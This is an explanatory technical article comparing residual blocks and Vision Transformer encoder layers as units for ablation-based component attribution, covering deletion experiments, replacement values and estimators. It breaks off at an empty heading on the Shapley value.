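# Residual blocks and transformer encoder layers as units of component attribution

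## Components, attribution scores and the two architectures

Component attribution explains a trained neural network's output in terms of the network's own parts, or components. Each component receives a score that represents its effect on one particular output, such as an image classifier's prediction for one photograph. An analyst can score small components individually, such as the more than twenty thousand filters in a common image classifier, each of which responds to some local pattern. Larger modules can also be scored. ResNets and Vision Transformers, two standard families of image classifier, are stacks of similar modules, called residual blocks in a ResNet and encoder layers in a Vision Transformer. The smaller standard sizes have eight to sixteen of these modules, and each module can receive a single score. A dozen scores are easier to read than twenty thousand, but each covers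 hundreds or thousands of small parts, and it is not obvious that such a coarse score still helps anyone understand or repair the network.

*Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhang, Han and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes component attribution from feature attribution, which scores the pixels of the input image, and data attribution, which scores the training images. All three use the same techniques (perturbation, gradients and linear approximation) but score different things.

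### A score is a prediction about ablation

*Decomposing and Editing Predictions by Modeling Model Computation* (Shah, Ilyas and Mądry, 2024) treats a trained model as a computation graph, in which each node is an operation on the results of earlier nodes. It formally defines a component as a node with its own trained parameters.

Component attribution explains a single number, $f_M(z)$, for a model $M$ and an example $z$, which is an image together with its correct label. For classifiers, Shah and colleagues use the correct-class margin, which is the network's logit (raw score) for the correct class minus the highest logit among the wrong classes. The margin is positive when the network is right and negative when it is wrong, so explaining an error means finding the components that lower the margin.

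Then comes the intervention. To ablate a component is to replace its output with something uninformative, and Shah and colleagues do this by setting the component's weights to zero. If $C'$ is any subset of the components, $f_M(z, C')$ is the margin on $z$ after the analyst has ablated everything in $C'$. Measuring it for one subset takes one run of the network. The number of subsets doubles with every added component, though, so with thousands of components nobody can measure them all, and a long list of measurements would explain little anyway. Component attribution puts a simple formula in place of the list:

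$$f_M(z, C') \approx b + \sum_{c_i \notin C'} w_i$$

Here $w_i$ is the score of component $c_i$ and $b$ is a constant. The predicted margin is $b$ plus the scores of the components left intact. For example, if a hypothetical network has three components with scores 2, −3 and 0.5, and $b$ is 0.2, the predicted margin for the intact network is −0.3, which is a misclassification. Ablating the second component raises the predicted margin to 2.7, which corrects the error. Ablating both the first and the second gives 0.7.

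These scores apply to only one image, so a component that matters a great deal for one photograph may score near zero for the next. The formula also assumes that a component contributes the same amount whichever other components are ablated. This is generally false in a deep network, because later components work on the output of earlier ones. Shah and colleagues acknowledge this and justify the method by testing it. Their estimator, COAR, fits the scores by regression on many random ablations, and they then compare its predictions with the results of new ablations.

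They also warn that ablation does not really remove a component. Zeroing its weights gives the rest of the network values unlike those it normally receives, and the score measures the effect of that disturbance. A large score is therefore evidence that the network, as trained, depends on the component, but it does not show how a network trained without the component would have behaved.

### The analyst chooses the components

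The analyst chooses the set of components, because the graph does not determine it. Shah and colleagues point out that a Transformer's components could be whole attention blocks, single attention heads or even single parameters, depending on the level of detail the analyst wants. This level of detail is the resolution of the analysis, which is coarse for blocks and fine for neurons.

In practice, limits on computation often determine how finely a model is divided. Shah and colleagues grouped the weight vectors of Phi-2, a language model, in tens because of the model's size, and still had 55,552 components. *Decomposing and Interpreting Image Representations via Text in ViTs Beyond CLIP* (2024), which splits the final representation of a Vision Transformer into contributions from its parts, goes no finer than attention heads and MLPs (the small feed-forward networks inside each layer) because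 the number of possible divisions would otherwise become too large. Neither choice is based on evidence that the network works in units of that size.

A residual block is a component in the same sense as a filter, because the definition only requires that we can ablate it and rerun the network. Shah and colleagues scored filters and weight vectors in their experiments. A block-level analysis applies their definition to far fewer components.

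Some researchers doubt that any of these architectural units is the right one. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025), a review of attempts to reverse-engineer networks, calls dividing them into neurons, heads or layers the naive approach. Individual neurons and heads often respond to several unrelated things, and some work on language models suggests that a representation can span several layers. *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* (2026) holds that an analysis with wrong assumptions about a network's basic units is doomed.

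This objection is a serious one against assigning a meaning to a component, as in "this block detects pens", but it matters less for attribution scores. Anyone can measure the margin with a block ablated, whatever the block represents and however badly its boundaries fit the network's concepts. Alternatives such as sparse autoencoders have problems too. They learn a new set of features from a network's activations, and these features are often easier to interpret than neurons. But *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (2026) notes that they are not a unique decomposition of what the network does, whereas a ResNet's architecture determines its list of residual blocks.

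### Residual networks

*Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2015) introduced the ResNet, a convolutional network. Each convolutional layer has a set of filters, which are small grids of weights. Each filter slides over the layer's input and produces one map of responses, called a channel, so a layer with 64 filters has 64 output channels. A "neuron" in such a network means one whole channel, which holds a separate value for every position in the image, so ablating a neuron affects all the positions together.

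A residual block is a group of two or three convolutional layers with a skip connection, a path that carries the block's input past those layers so that the network can add it to their output. Kaiming He and colleagues used skip connections to solve a training problem. On ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs in 1,000 classes, their 34-layer network without skip connections had a higher error rate than their 18-layer one (28.54% against 27.94%). With skip connections, the 34-layer network's error rate fell to 25.03%. They chose the block's boundaries to improve training, not to help explain the network.

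ResNet-50, the 50-layer version, starts with a single layer of 64 filters, followed by sixteen blocks in four stages of three, four, six and three. The feature maps stay the same size within a stage but shrink between stages, from 56×56 positions to 28×28, 14×14 and 7×7, while the number of channels grows. The network then averages each channel over its positions, and a final linear layer turns the averages into 1,000 logits.

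Each block of ResNet-50 has three layers. The first reduces the number of channels, the second detects patterns in 3×3 neighbourhoods, and the third increases the number of channels again. These layers have 64, 64 and 256 filters in a first-stage block (384 in total) and 512, 512 and 2,048 in a last-stage block (3,072 in total). Ranking the sixteen block scores therefore compares units of unequal size, since a last-stage block has eight times as many filters as a first-stage block. ResNet-18 is simpler, with two blocks in each stage and two 3×3 layers in each block.

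Two details of the design complicate ablation. First, where the number of channels grows, a block's input and output have different shapes, so in ResNet-50 the skip connection includes a small convolution, called a projection, that converts the input. Second, a normalisation step follows every convolution. If an analyst zeroes a filter's weights, this step still fills the channel with a constant, which may not be zero.

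### Vision Transformers

In *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words*, Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues (2020) applied the Transformer, an architecture from language processing, to images with as few changes as possible. Their model ViT-B/16 cuts a 224×224 image into 196 patches of 16×16 pixels and turns each patch into a vector of 768 numbers, called a patch token. The model adds one more vector to the sequence, the class token, which starts with no image content. The final classifier uses only the class token's state after the last layer, so the patches can affect the prediction only by changing that token within the layers.

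The 197 tokens pass through twelve encoder layers, each with two steps. The first, self-attention, is the only step in which tokens exchange information. Twelve attention heads work in parallel, each using its own weights to give every token a weighted mixture of information from all the tokens. *Cluster Paths* (2025) specifies 64 dimensions per head for this model size. The second step, the MLP, processes each token separately, expanding its 768 numbers to 3,072 hidden values and then compressing them to 768 again. In a Vision Transformer, "neuron" means one of these 3,072 hidden units.

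An encoder layer's attention and MLP steps each have a skip connection, so the layer contains two additions, whereas a residual block contains one. A low score for the whole layer doesn't show whether the attention step moved the wrong information between tokens or the MLP mishandled the information already there. An analyst can score the two steps separately to find out, which gives 24 components instead of twelve. All twelve encoder layers have the same dimensions, so differences in size don't complicate a ranking of their scores as they do for residual blocks.

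### How many units each resolution yields

The table gives the number of units for the standard designs. Its last column gives the component counts that Shah and colleagues report for their own models.

| Network | Large units | Units in between | Small units | Reported component count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 8 residual blocks | 16 convolutional layers inside the blocks | 3,904 filters | 2,306 filters |
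| ResNet-50 | 16 residual blocks | 48 convolutional layers inside the blocks | 22,720 filters | 22,720 filters |
| ViT-B/16 | 12 encoder layers | 144 attention heads and 12 MLPs | 36,864 MLP hidden units | 82,944 weight-matrix rows |

For ResNet-50, the reported count matches the design. The layer specifications of He and colleagues give 22,720 filters, excluding the projections on the skip connections. Sixty-four of these are in the opening layer, which lies outside all sixteen blocks, so an analyst has to decide whether to give that layer its own score.

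Shah and colleagues count every row of every weight matrix in the Vision Transformer's twelve encoder layers as a component, and their appendix calls these rows neurons. Each layer has 2,304 rows that compute the queries, keys and values for attention, 768 that combine the results of the heads, 3,072 for the MLP's hidden units and 768 for its output. That makes 6,912 per layer and 82,944 in all. Only 44% of these are MLP hidden units, the narrower meaning of "neuron", so anyone comparing "neuron-level" results on Vision Transformers across papers should check which count each paper uses.

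Shah and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes. They report 2,306 filters, well below the 3,904 in the standard design, so the model must be a narrower variant. An appendix gives 2,344 for what appears to be the same network, but the difference is too small to affect any conclusion.

### Two answers to one error

One of the photographs on which Shah and colleagues tested ResNet-50 is labeled "ballpoint pen", but the network classified it as "keyboard". The form an explanation of such an error takes depends on the size of the components an analyst studies. In a hypothetical example, an analyst working with blocks might attribute the error to block 14, while one working with channels might attribute it to 30 channels spread across nine blocks.

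Attributing a misclassification to block 14 means that block 14 has the most negative of the sixteen scores, and that the margin should rise above zero without it. A reader can check this by running the network once with block 14 switched off, and can then try other misclassified photographs to see whether the same block also has the most negative score for them. Block 14 is the first block of the last stage, so the attribution points to a late part of the network, where the maps have shrunk to 7×7 positions, though the block may only have amplified a mistake that began earlier. Leaving block 14 switched off would not be a sensible repair, because it would disable 3,072 filters, 13.5% of the total, and the classification of many other photographs presumably depends on them.

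The 30 channels are 0.13% of the filters, and switching them off is a plausible repair. In the real case, Shah and colleagues ablated only three filters. This changed the prediction from "keyboard" to "ballpoint pen", while the average margin over the training and validation images stayed the same. The photographs most affected by the edit showed pen-like objects, which gives some idea of what the filters were doing. A reader with a list of 30 channels can run the same check, or collect the images that excite each channel most strongly and look for a common pattern.

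That list takes more work to obtain, since the analyst has to score all 22,720 filters to find the 30 that matter. It is also harder to turn into an account of the error, because the 30 channels are spread across nine blocks and the analyst can't tell from the scores alone whether they form one mechanism or several. A reader can't derive either answer from the other. Block 14's score might come from hundreds of filters that each contribute a little, so few of them would appear among the 30. The first answer also depends on ResNet-50 still working as a classifier with block 14 switched off, which is far from obvious because the block is one of sixteen applied in sequence.

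## Why a residual block or encoder layer can be removed as one piece

ResNet-50 has a chance of working with block 14 switched off because a skip connection carries the block's input past it. Let $y_{i-1}$ stand for the feature maps that enter block $i$, and let $f_i$ be everything the block's own layers compute from them. Veit, Wilber and Belongie (2016), in *Residual Networks Behave Like Ensembles of Relatively Shallow Networks*, write the block's output as

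$$y_i = y_{i-1} + f_i(y_{i-1})$$

Deleting block $i$ removes its residual branch $f_i$ but keeps the skip connection, so $y_i = y_{i-1}$. The next block still receives feature maps of the right shape, but without the output that $f_i$ would have added.

An encoder layer makes two additions of this kind. Viespoli and Nanni (2026), in *Retraining-Free Depth Pruning of Vision Transformers*, put a switch on each, $m_A$ for attention and $m_M$ for the MLP:

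$$Y_l = X_l + m_A\,\mathrm{Attn}(\mathrm{LN}(X_l))$$

$$X_{l+1} = Y_l + m_M\,\mathrm{MLP}(\mathrm{LN}(Y_l))$$

$X_l$ holds the tokens that enter layer $l$, and $Y_l$ holds the tokens between its two sublayers. LN is layer normalisation, which rescales each token's vector to a standard spread. The layer runs normally when both switches are 1, and setting both to 0 gives $X_{l+1} = X_l$, as with a deleted residual block. Substituting the first equation into the second shows that the whole layer also has the form $x + f(x)$, where $f(x)$ is the attention update plus the MLP update computed from the tokens after attention has changed them.

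In both architectures a running sum passes from one addition to the next. Researchers call it the residual stream.

### What a deleted channel leaves

A channel inside a block has no bypass. The next convolution computes each of its outputs as a weighted sum over all its input channels, and training set those weights with every channel present. Deleting one channel removes its term from every sum, and nothing else supplies that information at that point. Losing one term among several hundred usually does little harm, far less than deleting a whole block. But the next convolution is then missing an input it was trained with, whereas the network left after deleting a block is a shorter one of the same design.

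The contrast does not hold for every channel. *UnAct* (2026), a paper on making a trained network forget selected data, damps individual channels of a ResNet-18. According to its appendix, a damped channel at the end of a block still receives signal through the skip connection. The same is true when a filter in the last convolution of a block is deleted, which removes only what the block adds to that channel. In ResNet-50, 15,104 of the 22,720 filters, about two thirds, are of this kind. Deleting any of the 7,552 filters in the first two layers of the blocks leaves a gap. Deleting a hidden unit in a Vision Transformer's MLP does too, but only in the update that the MLP adds to the residual stream.

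Damage to the stream itself is a different case, because the skip connection carries it forward. *Intriguing Properties of Vision Transformers* (2021) dropped a percentage of the features entering each block. The large Vision Transformer, ViT-L, still performed well with 25% of them missing, whereas drops in the early stages of ResNet-50 caused large losses. According to the paper, comparing such different architectures means little, but the ResNet result shows that an intact stream matters.

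### Eight paths through three blocks

Veit and colleagues explain the effect of a deletion by unrolling the formula. For three blocks, repeated substitution gives

$$y_3 = y_0 + f_1(y_0) + f_2\big(y_0 + f_1(y_0)\big) + f_3\big(y_0 + f_1(y_0) + f_2(y_0 + f_1(y_0))\big)$$

At each block the signal can go through the branch or skip it, which makes $2 \times 2 \times 2 = 8$ paths from input to output. They are easiest to list if one pretends for a moment that the branches are linear. The network is then the product $(1+f_3)(1+f_2)(1+f_1)$, which multiplies out to

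$$1 + f_1 + f_2 + f_3 + f_2f_1 + f_3f_1 + f_3f_2 + f_3f_2f_1$$

Deleting the second block removes the four terms that contain $f_2$. The remaining four terms, $1$, $f_1$, $f_3$ and $f_3f_1$, are the paths of an intact two-block network.

A residual network with $n$ blocks has $2^n$ paths, and deleting a block halves that number. ResNet-50 has sixteen blocks, so deleting one reduces the number of paths from 65,536 to 32,768. Each of the twelve encoder layers in ViT-B/16 contains two residual additions, so deleting a layer leaves a quarter of the paths. A convolutional network without skip connections has only one path, and deleting any layer breaks it.

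The eight paths describe the wiring and are not separate contributions to the output. Real branches are nonlinear, so $f_2(y_0 + f_1(y_0))$ does not split into $f_2(y_0)$ plus $f_2(f_1(y_0))$. Later theory has tried to be more exact. *On residual network depth* (2025) derives an explicit formula for the collection of networks hidden in a ResNet, which combines simpler and more complex models in a hierarchy. *Do ResNets Route?* (2026) studies the residual branches together with their interactions instead of treating paths as additive outputs. The path count also implies nothing about accuracy. Half the paths might survive a deletion and still give wrong answers, so the effect on accuracy has to be measured by experiment.

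### Deleting blocks from trained ResNets

Veit and colleagues trained a 110-layer ResNet with 54 residual blocks on CIFAR-10 in the standard way, without randomly switching off blocks during training. They then deleted one block at a time and measured the test error without retraining. For comparison, they trained a 15-layer VGG, an older convolutional design without skip connections. They gave all its layers 128 channels so that they could remove any layer and still connect its neighbours.

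Deleting any single layer of the VGG reduced its accuracy to chance, or 10% on ten classes. In the ResNet, most deletions made no noticeable difference, though deleting a block that shrinks the feature maps had a modest effect. A 200-layer ResNet with 66 blocks, trained on ImageNet, behaved similarly, but deleting the blocks that shrink the feature maps had a larger effect.

Deleting several blocks at random raised the error smoothly. The intact network had an error rate of 6.10%. With ten blocks gone the error was around 20%, and with twenty gone performance fell severely. The paper describes the loss up to ten deletions as slight, which is generous for an error rate that has roughly tripled. (It also puts the surviving share of paths at about one in a million. Ten halvings leave about one in a thousand.)

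Veit and colleagues explain this tolerance by the length of the paths. They measured how much gradient, the signal that adjusts the weights in training, arrives along paths of each length. Almost all of it came through paths of 5 to 17 blocks, which are 0.45% of the total. Deletions mostly destroy longer paths. After $d$ deletions from $n$ blocks, the share of paths of length $x$ that survive is

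$$\binom{n-d}{x} \Big/ \binom{n}{x}$$

Removing ten of 54 blocks leaves intact 34% of the paths that pass through five blocks, 10% of those that pass through ten, and fewer than 0.04% of those that pass through 27. As a check, Veit and colleagues trained a new network using only 23 randomly chosen blocks for each batch, which limits training to short paths. The network reached 5.96% error.

These results are now ten years old, and the networks were much deeper than ResNet-18 or ResNet-50. Deleting one block removes 1/54 of the blocks in a 54-block network, but an eighth of those in ResNet-18. *Revealing the Dark Secrets of Extremely Large Kernel ConvNets on Robustness* (2024) gives some reason to doubt that ResNets always tolerate deletion so well. It compared the performance of several image classifiers with blocks missing and left ResNet out as "much more fragile than ViT-B", which itself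 lost almost all its accuracy once a third of its layers were gone. The 2016 experiment shows that skip connections make a clean deletion possible, but not that ResNet-50 stays accurate after one, so an analyst who wants to score its sixteen blocks should first measure the accuracy with each block deleted in turn.

### Deleting layers from Vision Transformers

*Understanding Robustness of Transformers for Image Classification* (2021) extended the experiment to Vision Transformers. It tested the base and large models, ViT-B and ViT-L, each with two patch sizes and three pretraining datasets, and deleted whole encoder layers, attention sublayers and MLP sublayers separately. Removing any single layer except the first caused no substantial loss of accuracy. The study then deleted random sets of layers, always keeping the first, with 25 sets for each number of deletions. As more layers were removed,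 accuracy fell quickly in the smaller models and more gradually in the larger ones. Models pretrained on more data tolerated fewer deletions, perhaps because they use more of their capacity.

Raghu, Unterthiner and colleagues (2021), in *Do Vision Transformers See Like Convolutional Neural Networks?*, measured the ratio of the size of the skip connection's vector to the size of the branch's update at each addition. A high ratio means that the branch changes the vector little. The ratios were much higher throughout ViT-B/16 than in ResNet-50, so deleting a branch should disturb the Transformer less. They also trained Vision Transformers with the skip connections missing from one layer. When that layer was in the middle of the network, accuracy fell by 4%, and the representations before it no longer resembled those after it. These models could adapt throughout training, so removing the skip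 connections from a trained network that relies on them would probably reduce accuracy further.

The ratios also differ between tokens. In the first half of ViT-B/16, the class token stays mostly unchanged while the branches rewrite the patch tokens, and in the second half this reverses. Because the classifier uses only the class token, deleting a late layer removes part of the process that gathers information for the prediction, while deleting an early layer changes the patch tokens that later layers gather it from. Two layers can therefore have equal scores for different reasons.

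Newer experiments suggest that models of standard size tolerate layer removal less well. Viespoli and Nanni removed encoder layers without retraining, starting with those that least changed the direction of the residual stream. ViT-Base's accuracy on ImageNet, initially 80.3%, fell by 7 points after they removed one layer and to 3.3% after they removed four. Either a 7-point loss would not have counted as substantial in the 2021 study, or the ranking picked a layer that matters a lot for accuracy, which is possible because the ranking ignores accuracy. In any case, an analyst who ablates four layers of this model together is measuring a model that can barely classify images.

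DeiT-Base has the same twelve-layer architecture but was trained only on ImageNet's 1.28 million images, with strong augmentation, and it tolerated about twice as many removals. This agrees with the 2021 finding about pretraining data, and it means that a model's tolerance can't be predicted from its architecture alone. Greater depth does help, though. In the 2024 comparison, ViT-L, which has twice as many layers as ViT-B, still had around 75% accuracy with a third of its layers removed. DINOv2-Giant, a 40-layer model trained without labels, kept 98.4% of its original accuracy after Viespoli and Nanni removed ten whole layers.

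Some of the accuracy lost when layers are removed may come from a mismatch between the shortened network and its classifier. When Viespoli and Nanni trained a new final layer for each shortened model and changed nothing else, all the models tolerated considerably more removal. DINOv2-Giant kept a median of 98.0% of its accuracy over twelve datasets after losing 40 of its 80 sublayers. An attribution score measures the effect on the original classifier's output, so a layer can score high even though most of the useful information survives its removal.

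### Redundant runs of layers

The 2021 study found that neighbouring layers of a Vision Transformer form groups with similar representations, and interpreted this as a sign of redundancy. Research since late 2025 has examined what the redundancy consists of, and the answer affects how to interpret a low score.

Jacobs, Fel and colleagues (2025), in *Block-Recurrent Dynamics in ViTs*, propose that a trained Vision Transformer works in a few phases, each a run of consecutive layers that do nearly the same thing. To test this, they used an algorithm to split the network into phases wherever the similarity between layers dropped. For each phase, they trained one replacement layer, applied repeatedly, to reproduce the output of each original layer in turn. Two such layers recovered 96% of DINOv2's ImageNet accuracy, and three recovered 98%. In a separate test on the base-sized DINOv2, swapping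 layers within a phase preserved accuracy, but putting in a layer from another phase made the model collapse.

Tomar, Aasan and colleagues (2026), in *A Smaller Transformer in Your Transformer*, dispute that repetition is the essential point. In their view the layers of a phase take many small steps towards a result that one layer could reach directly. They replaced each run of similar layers with a single new layer and trained the shortened network to match the original at the end of every run. ImageNet accuracy (in %) hardly suffered when they halved the depth:

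| Model | Original, 12 layers | 6 layers | 5 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeiT-III | 83.1 | 82.8 | 82.1 |
| DINOv2 | 84.6 | 84.2 | 82.4 |
| DINOv3 | 85.2 | 84.4 | 83.4 |

Performance dropped much more on segmentation, which requires a label for every part of the image. At six layers, the standard overlap score fell from 47.3 to 42.9 for DINOv2 and from 54.9 to 47.4 for DINOv3. Layers that look redundant in a classification test may still perform useful computation on the patch tokens.

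If Jacobs and colleagues or Tomar and colleagues are right, a network may depend heavily on what a block does even when deleting the block is harmless, whereas in 2016 the natural conclusion was that the network did not depend much on that block. Neighbouring blocks may do enough of the same processing to compensate, so all the layers of an important phase could receive low individual scores. An analyst can check for this by ablating all the layers of the phase together, and for some models the phase may be a better component than the layer. The shortened networks don't prove that the original layers were dispensable, because both groups had to train the replacements. Viespoli and Nanni's ViT-Base had no such training and lost nearly all its performance when four layers were removed.

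### Where the removal is less clean

The formula $y_i = y_{i-1} + f_i(y_{i-1})$ is not exact for blocks that change the shape of their feature maps. In these blocks, the skip connection contains a projection $P$, so deleting the branch leaves $P y_{i-1}$. The projection was trained together with the branch, so its output alone may be a poor substitute for the sum. This affects three of the eight blocks in ResNet-18 and four of the sixteen in ResNet-50, including block 14. The blocks with a visible effect in Veit and colleagues' experiments also changed shape, so a high score for such a block may partly reflect the projection left behind after deletion. Encoder layers of a standard Vision Transformer avoid this problem because they all keep the same shape.

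In the original ResNet design, the addition is followed by a ReLU, which sets negative values to zero. Bourceanu, De La Fuente and colleagues (2025), in *Foundations and Models in Modern Computer Vision*, note that some later versions leave it out, and Veit and colleagues used a version with the activations moved inside the branch. *Hilbert Operator for Progressive Encoding (HOPE)* (2026), which removes residual blocks to compress networks, describes a removed block in the original design as an identity before the activation. For most blocks it is also an identity after the activation, because the block's input has already passed through a ReLU and contains no negative values. At a projection the values can be negative, and the ReLU clips them. The ReLU is a bigger problem for the unrolled view, because in the intact network it also clips the sums, so the stream is no longer a simple total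 of what the blocks have added.

Normalisation interferes in two ways. A ResNet's batch normalisation turns a filter's response $z$ into

$$w\,\frac{z-\mu}{\sigma} + b$$

where $w$ and $b$ are trained weights and $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and spread that the network recorded in training. After a block deletion the later blocks go on using values of $\mu$ and $\sigma$ from the intact network, which may no longer fit. The other problem is the constant that normalisation puts into a channel whose weights are zero. If an analyst zeroes all the filters of a ResNet-50 block, the last normalisation still adds $b - w\mu/\sigma$ to every channel of the stream, and the block is not really gone. The analyst has to cut the branch after its last normalisation, or else set $w$ and $b$ to zero as well. *UnAct* scales the filter, $w$ and $b$ together when it damps a channel.

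Layer normalisation in a Vision Transformer uses no stored statistics and rescales each token according to its current values. It therefore tolerates a deletion better than normalisation with stored statistics, but the deletion can change the scaling of everything else in the token.

An encoder layer also contains two sublayers, attention and an MLP. If an analyst removes only the attention, the MLP still runs, on tokens that lack the attention update. Removing the whole layer removes the MLP's response too. Evidence is mixed on which removal does more harm. In the 2021 study, removing single sublayers did less harm than removing whole layers, which suggested that the two sublayers had not adapted to each other much. Viespoli and Nanni found the opposite in DINOv2-Giant. The model kept 98.4% of its original accuracy after they removed ten whole layers, but only 83.7% after they removed ten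 attention sublayers and 89.5% after they removed ten MLPs. They ranked each kind of unit separately, so the ten attention sublayers need not come from the same ten layers, which may explain part of the difference. Still, the result suggests that in some models a whole encoder layer is a more natural piece to remove than either sublayer.

Whether attention or the MLP is more dispensable depends on the model. Using their ranking, Viespoli and Nanni removed attention first in DINOv2 but MLPs first in ViT and DeiT. In language models, earlier work with the same method had found attention consistently more redundant than MLPs.

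### Zero, mean or resampled values

Ablating a component means replacing its value with another. For a block, the value to replace is the update $f_i(y_{i-1})$. Replacing the whole output $y_i$ would also erase the stream, including everything earlier blocks had added to it, and would make every block look indispensable. The table compares the usual replacements for a block's update with the same replacements for a channel inside a block.

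| Replacement | Block's update | Channel inside a block |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | The stream keeps its earlier value, without any constant shift that the block normally adds | The next convolution receives zeros at every position |
| Mean over many images | The stream gets the block's average update and loses only the part specific to this image | The next convolution receives the channel's usual level |
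| Value from another image (resampling) | The stream gets a realistic update, which may contain evidence for the wrong class | The next convolution receives a realistic pattern that does not match the other channels |

How far a replacement takes the network from familiar inputs depends on the component. For a channel with batch normalisation, zeroing the filter's weights puts the channel $|\mu|/\sigma$ standard deviations from its average, so the intervention is mild if the channel's mean response is near zero and drastic if its response is large and steady. Replacing the channel with its mean gives a distance of zero by construction. A zero applied after a ReLU is also fairly harmless at any single position, because ReLU channels are often zero somewhere, but a channel may never be zero over a whole image.

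For an encoder layer, Viespoli and Nanni compute the cosine similarity between its input and its output, which is a rough measure of the same thing. If the two point in nearly the same direction, setting the update to zero barely changes the stream's direction. But cosine similarity ignores length, which can matter a good deal. Tomar and colleagues found that the vectors in DINOv3 become 63 times longer between the first layer and the last, and that in the late layers of the self-supervised models the update is larger than the stream it is added to. Zeroing such an update leaves a much shorter vector than later layers normally receive. Layer normalisation corrects the length of the next branch's input, but the next update then makes up a larger share of the sum than it did in training.

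Parodi, Matelsky and Segado (2026) show in *Zero-Ablation Overstates Register Content Dependence in DINO Vision Transformers* that replacing a component with zeros can make its content seem more important than it is. Some Vision Transformers have register tokens, which are extra tokens that hold global information and don't correspond to any part of the image. When Parodi and colleagues replaced the registers' contents with zeros after every layer, the classification accuracy of a small DINOv3 fell from 62.0% to 25.4%, which made the registers look essential. When they instead used average values, random noise with matching mean and variance, or registers from other images, accuracy stayed within about a tenth of a point of 62%. The model needed register-like values in those positions, but their exact content hardly mattered. Mean replacement does expose a component whose content matters,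 since replacing the class token with its average reduced accuracy to 0.1%, as zeroing it did.

Parodi and colleagues tested registers rather than blocks or channels, and their replacement overwrote part of the stream itself. Deleting a block removes only its update to the stream. Setting that update to zero should therefore be less disruptive than zeroing the registers was, because the skip connection still carries a realistic stream. Zeroing is riskiest for blocks that add a large constant shift. Parodi and colleagues also cite work on language models in which the choice of replacement changed which components appeared important, so it is worth computing block scores with both zero and mean replacement and checking whether the ranking stays the same.

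### Comparing positions across training runs

Several works treat whole blocks or layers as their units, mostly for practical reasons. Viespoli and Nanni note that a model with whole layers missing is still a standard model that ordinary software can run. *Hilbert Operator for Progressive Encoding (HOPE)* adds block removal to its finer compression steps so that one measure of cost covers both. *Do ResNets Route?* uses residual branches because it investigates whether they form specialised units for particular inputs. None of these reasons concerns attribution scores. The case for blocks as units of attribution, and a further argument about comparisons between networks, are reconstructed from the architecture and the deletion experiments.

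Suppose someone trains the same Vision Transformer twice from different random starting weights and wants to know whether the two models rely on the same parts. Comparing neuron 17 in one with neuron 17 in the other makes no sense. Leaving out constants, an MLP computes $W_2\,\sigma(W_1x)$, where $\sigma$ acts on each hidden unit separately. If the matrix $P$ shuffles the units, then

$$(W_2P^{\top})\,\sigma(PW_1x) = W_2\,\sigma(W_1x)$$

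and the shuffled MLP gives the same output for every input. Its 3,072 hidden units have 3,072! equivalent orderings, and chance decides which one a training run ends up with. The attention heads in a layer have the same freedom, as do the filters in the first two layers of a ResNet-50 block. The channels of the stream have less, since a plain skip connection adds channel 17 to channel 17 and any shuffle has to be the same throughout a stage. An analyst can try to match neurons by their responses to the same images, but the matching is itself an estimate. Raghu and colleagues avoid the problem by comparing whole layers with centred kernel alignment, a similarity measure that stays the same when neurons change places.

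Blocks have no exact symmetry of this kind, because block 4 works on the output of block 3 and swapping the two generally changes the function. Block 4 therefore has the same position in different runs, and two lists of sixteen scores can be compared block by block.

Layers at the same position in two training runs may not do the same job. Veit and colleagues also shuffled the blocks of their 54-block ResNet by swapping random pairs of matching shape, and the error rose only gradually as the shuffling increased. Jacobs and colleagues found that swapping layers within a phase did no harm. If swapping two neighbouring layers barely matters, a task could by chance end up in layer 6 in one run and layer 7 in the next. Comparing the two runs' scores layer by layer would then show a difference even though the models work alike.

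Training can also change how much each block contributes. *Towards an Optimal Control Perspective of ResNet Training* (2025) trained a ResNet on CIFAR-10 with an extra loss term on the intermediate stages. The first twelve blocks alone then reached 91.26% accuracy, against 91.64% for the full network, so the later blocks added very little. Layers at the same relative depth in different architectures also do not correspond. Raghu and colleagues found that the lower half of a ResNet's layers resembles roughly the lowest quarter of a Vision Transformer's, and that the last third of the Transformer does not closely resemble any part of the ResNet.

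It is therefore safer to compare phases than single layers. It is also safer to compare the stages of a ResNet, because the architecture fixes their boundaries. A direct test would be to train one architecture many times with the same recipe, changing only the random seed, and compare the block scores on the same images. Viespoli and Nanni's comparison of ViT-Base with DeiT-Base is not such a test, because the two models differ in data and training recipe as well as seed.

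## How block scores are estimated, and what finer units cost

Deleting a block and rerunning the network gives one measurement. To score every block, an analyst must choose which combinations to delete and how to turn the outputs into scores. The three main estimators make these choices differently, and their scores can disagree even when every measurement is exact.

A made-up network with three blocks is small enough to show why. Suppose an analyst runs it on one image with every possible set of surviving blocks and gets these margins:

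| Surviving blocks | none | 1 | 2 | 3 | 1, 2 | 1, 3 | 2, 3 | 1, 2, 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output $v$ | 0 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 6 |

The intact network's output is $v(1,2,3) = 6$.

### Removing one block at a time

The simplest estimator, leave-one-out, deletes each block in turn from the intact network and records how far the output falls. Without block 1 the output is $v(2,3) = 3$, so block 1 scores $6 - 3 = 3$. Block 2 scores $6 - 2 = 4$ and block 3 scores $6 - 5 = 1$.

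These scores add up to 8, but the network's output is only 6. Blocks 1 and 2 produce 2 and 1 on their own but 5 together, and deleting either one removes the extra 2, so both scores include it. Redundancy has the opposite effect. If either of two blocks could produce the full output alone, both would score zero.

Trained networks contain such backups. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) studied a known case in the language model GPT-2-small, where three attention heads help complete a sentence with the right person's name. The margin between the right name and the wrong one was originally 2.57, and ablating all three heads changed it by only 0.28 because eight other heads took over. Gong and colleagues prove that any method that measures components individually in the intact network can fail to distinguish a completely dormant backup from an irrelevant component.

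The proposed remedy is to remove the known components, score every other component again, and look for scores that have grown. Ranking heads by this growth separated the eight backup heads from the others with an AUC of 0.941, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Ordinary single ablation gave an AUC of 0.603. The method takes two runs per candidate plus two shared runs. With blocks, an analyst can test every pair without a known set, since a 12-layer Vision Transformer has only 66 pairs of layers to delete.

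### The Shapley value

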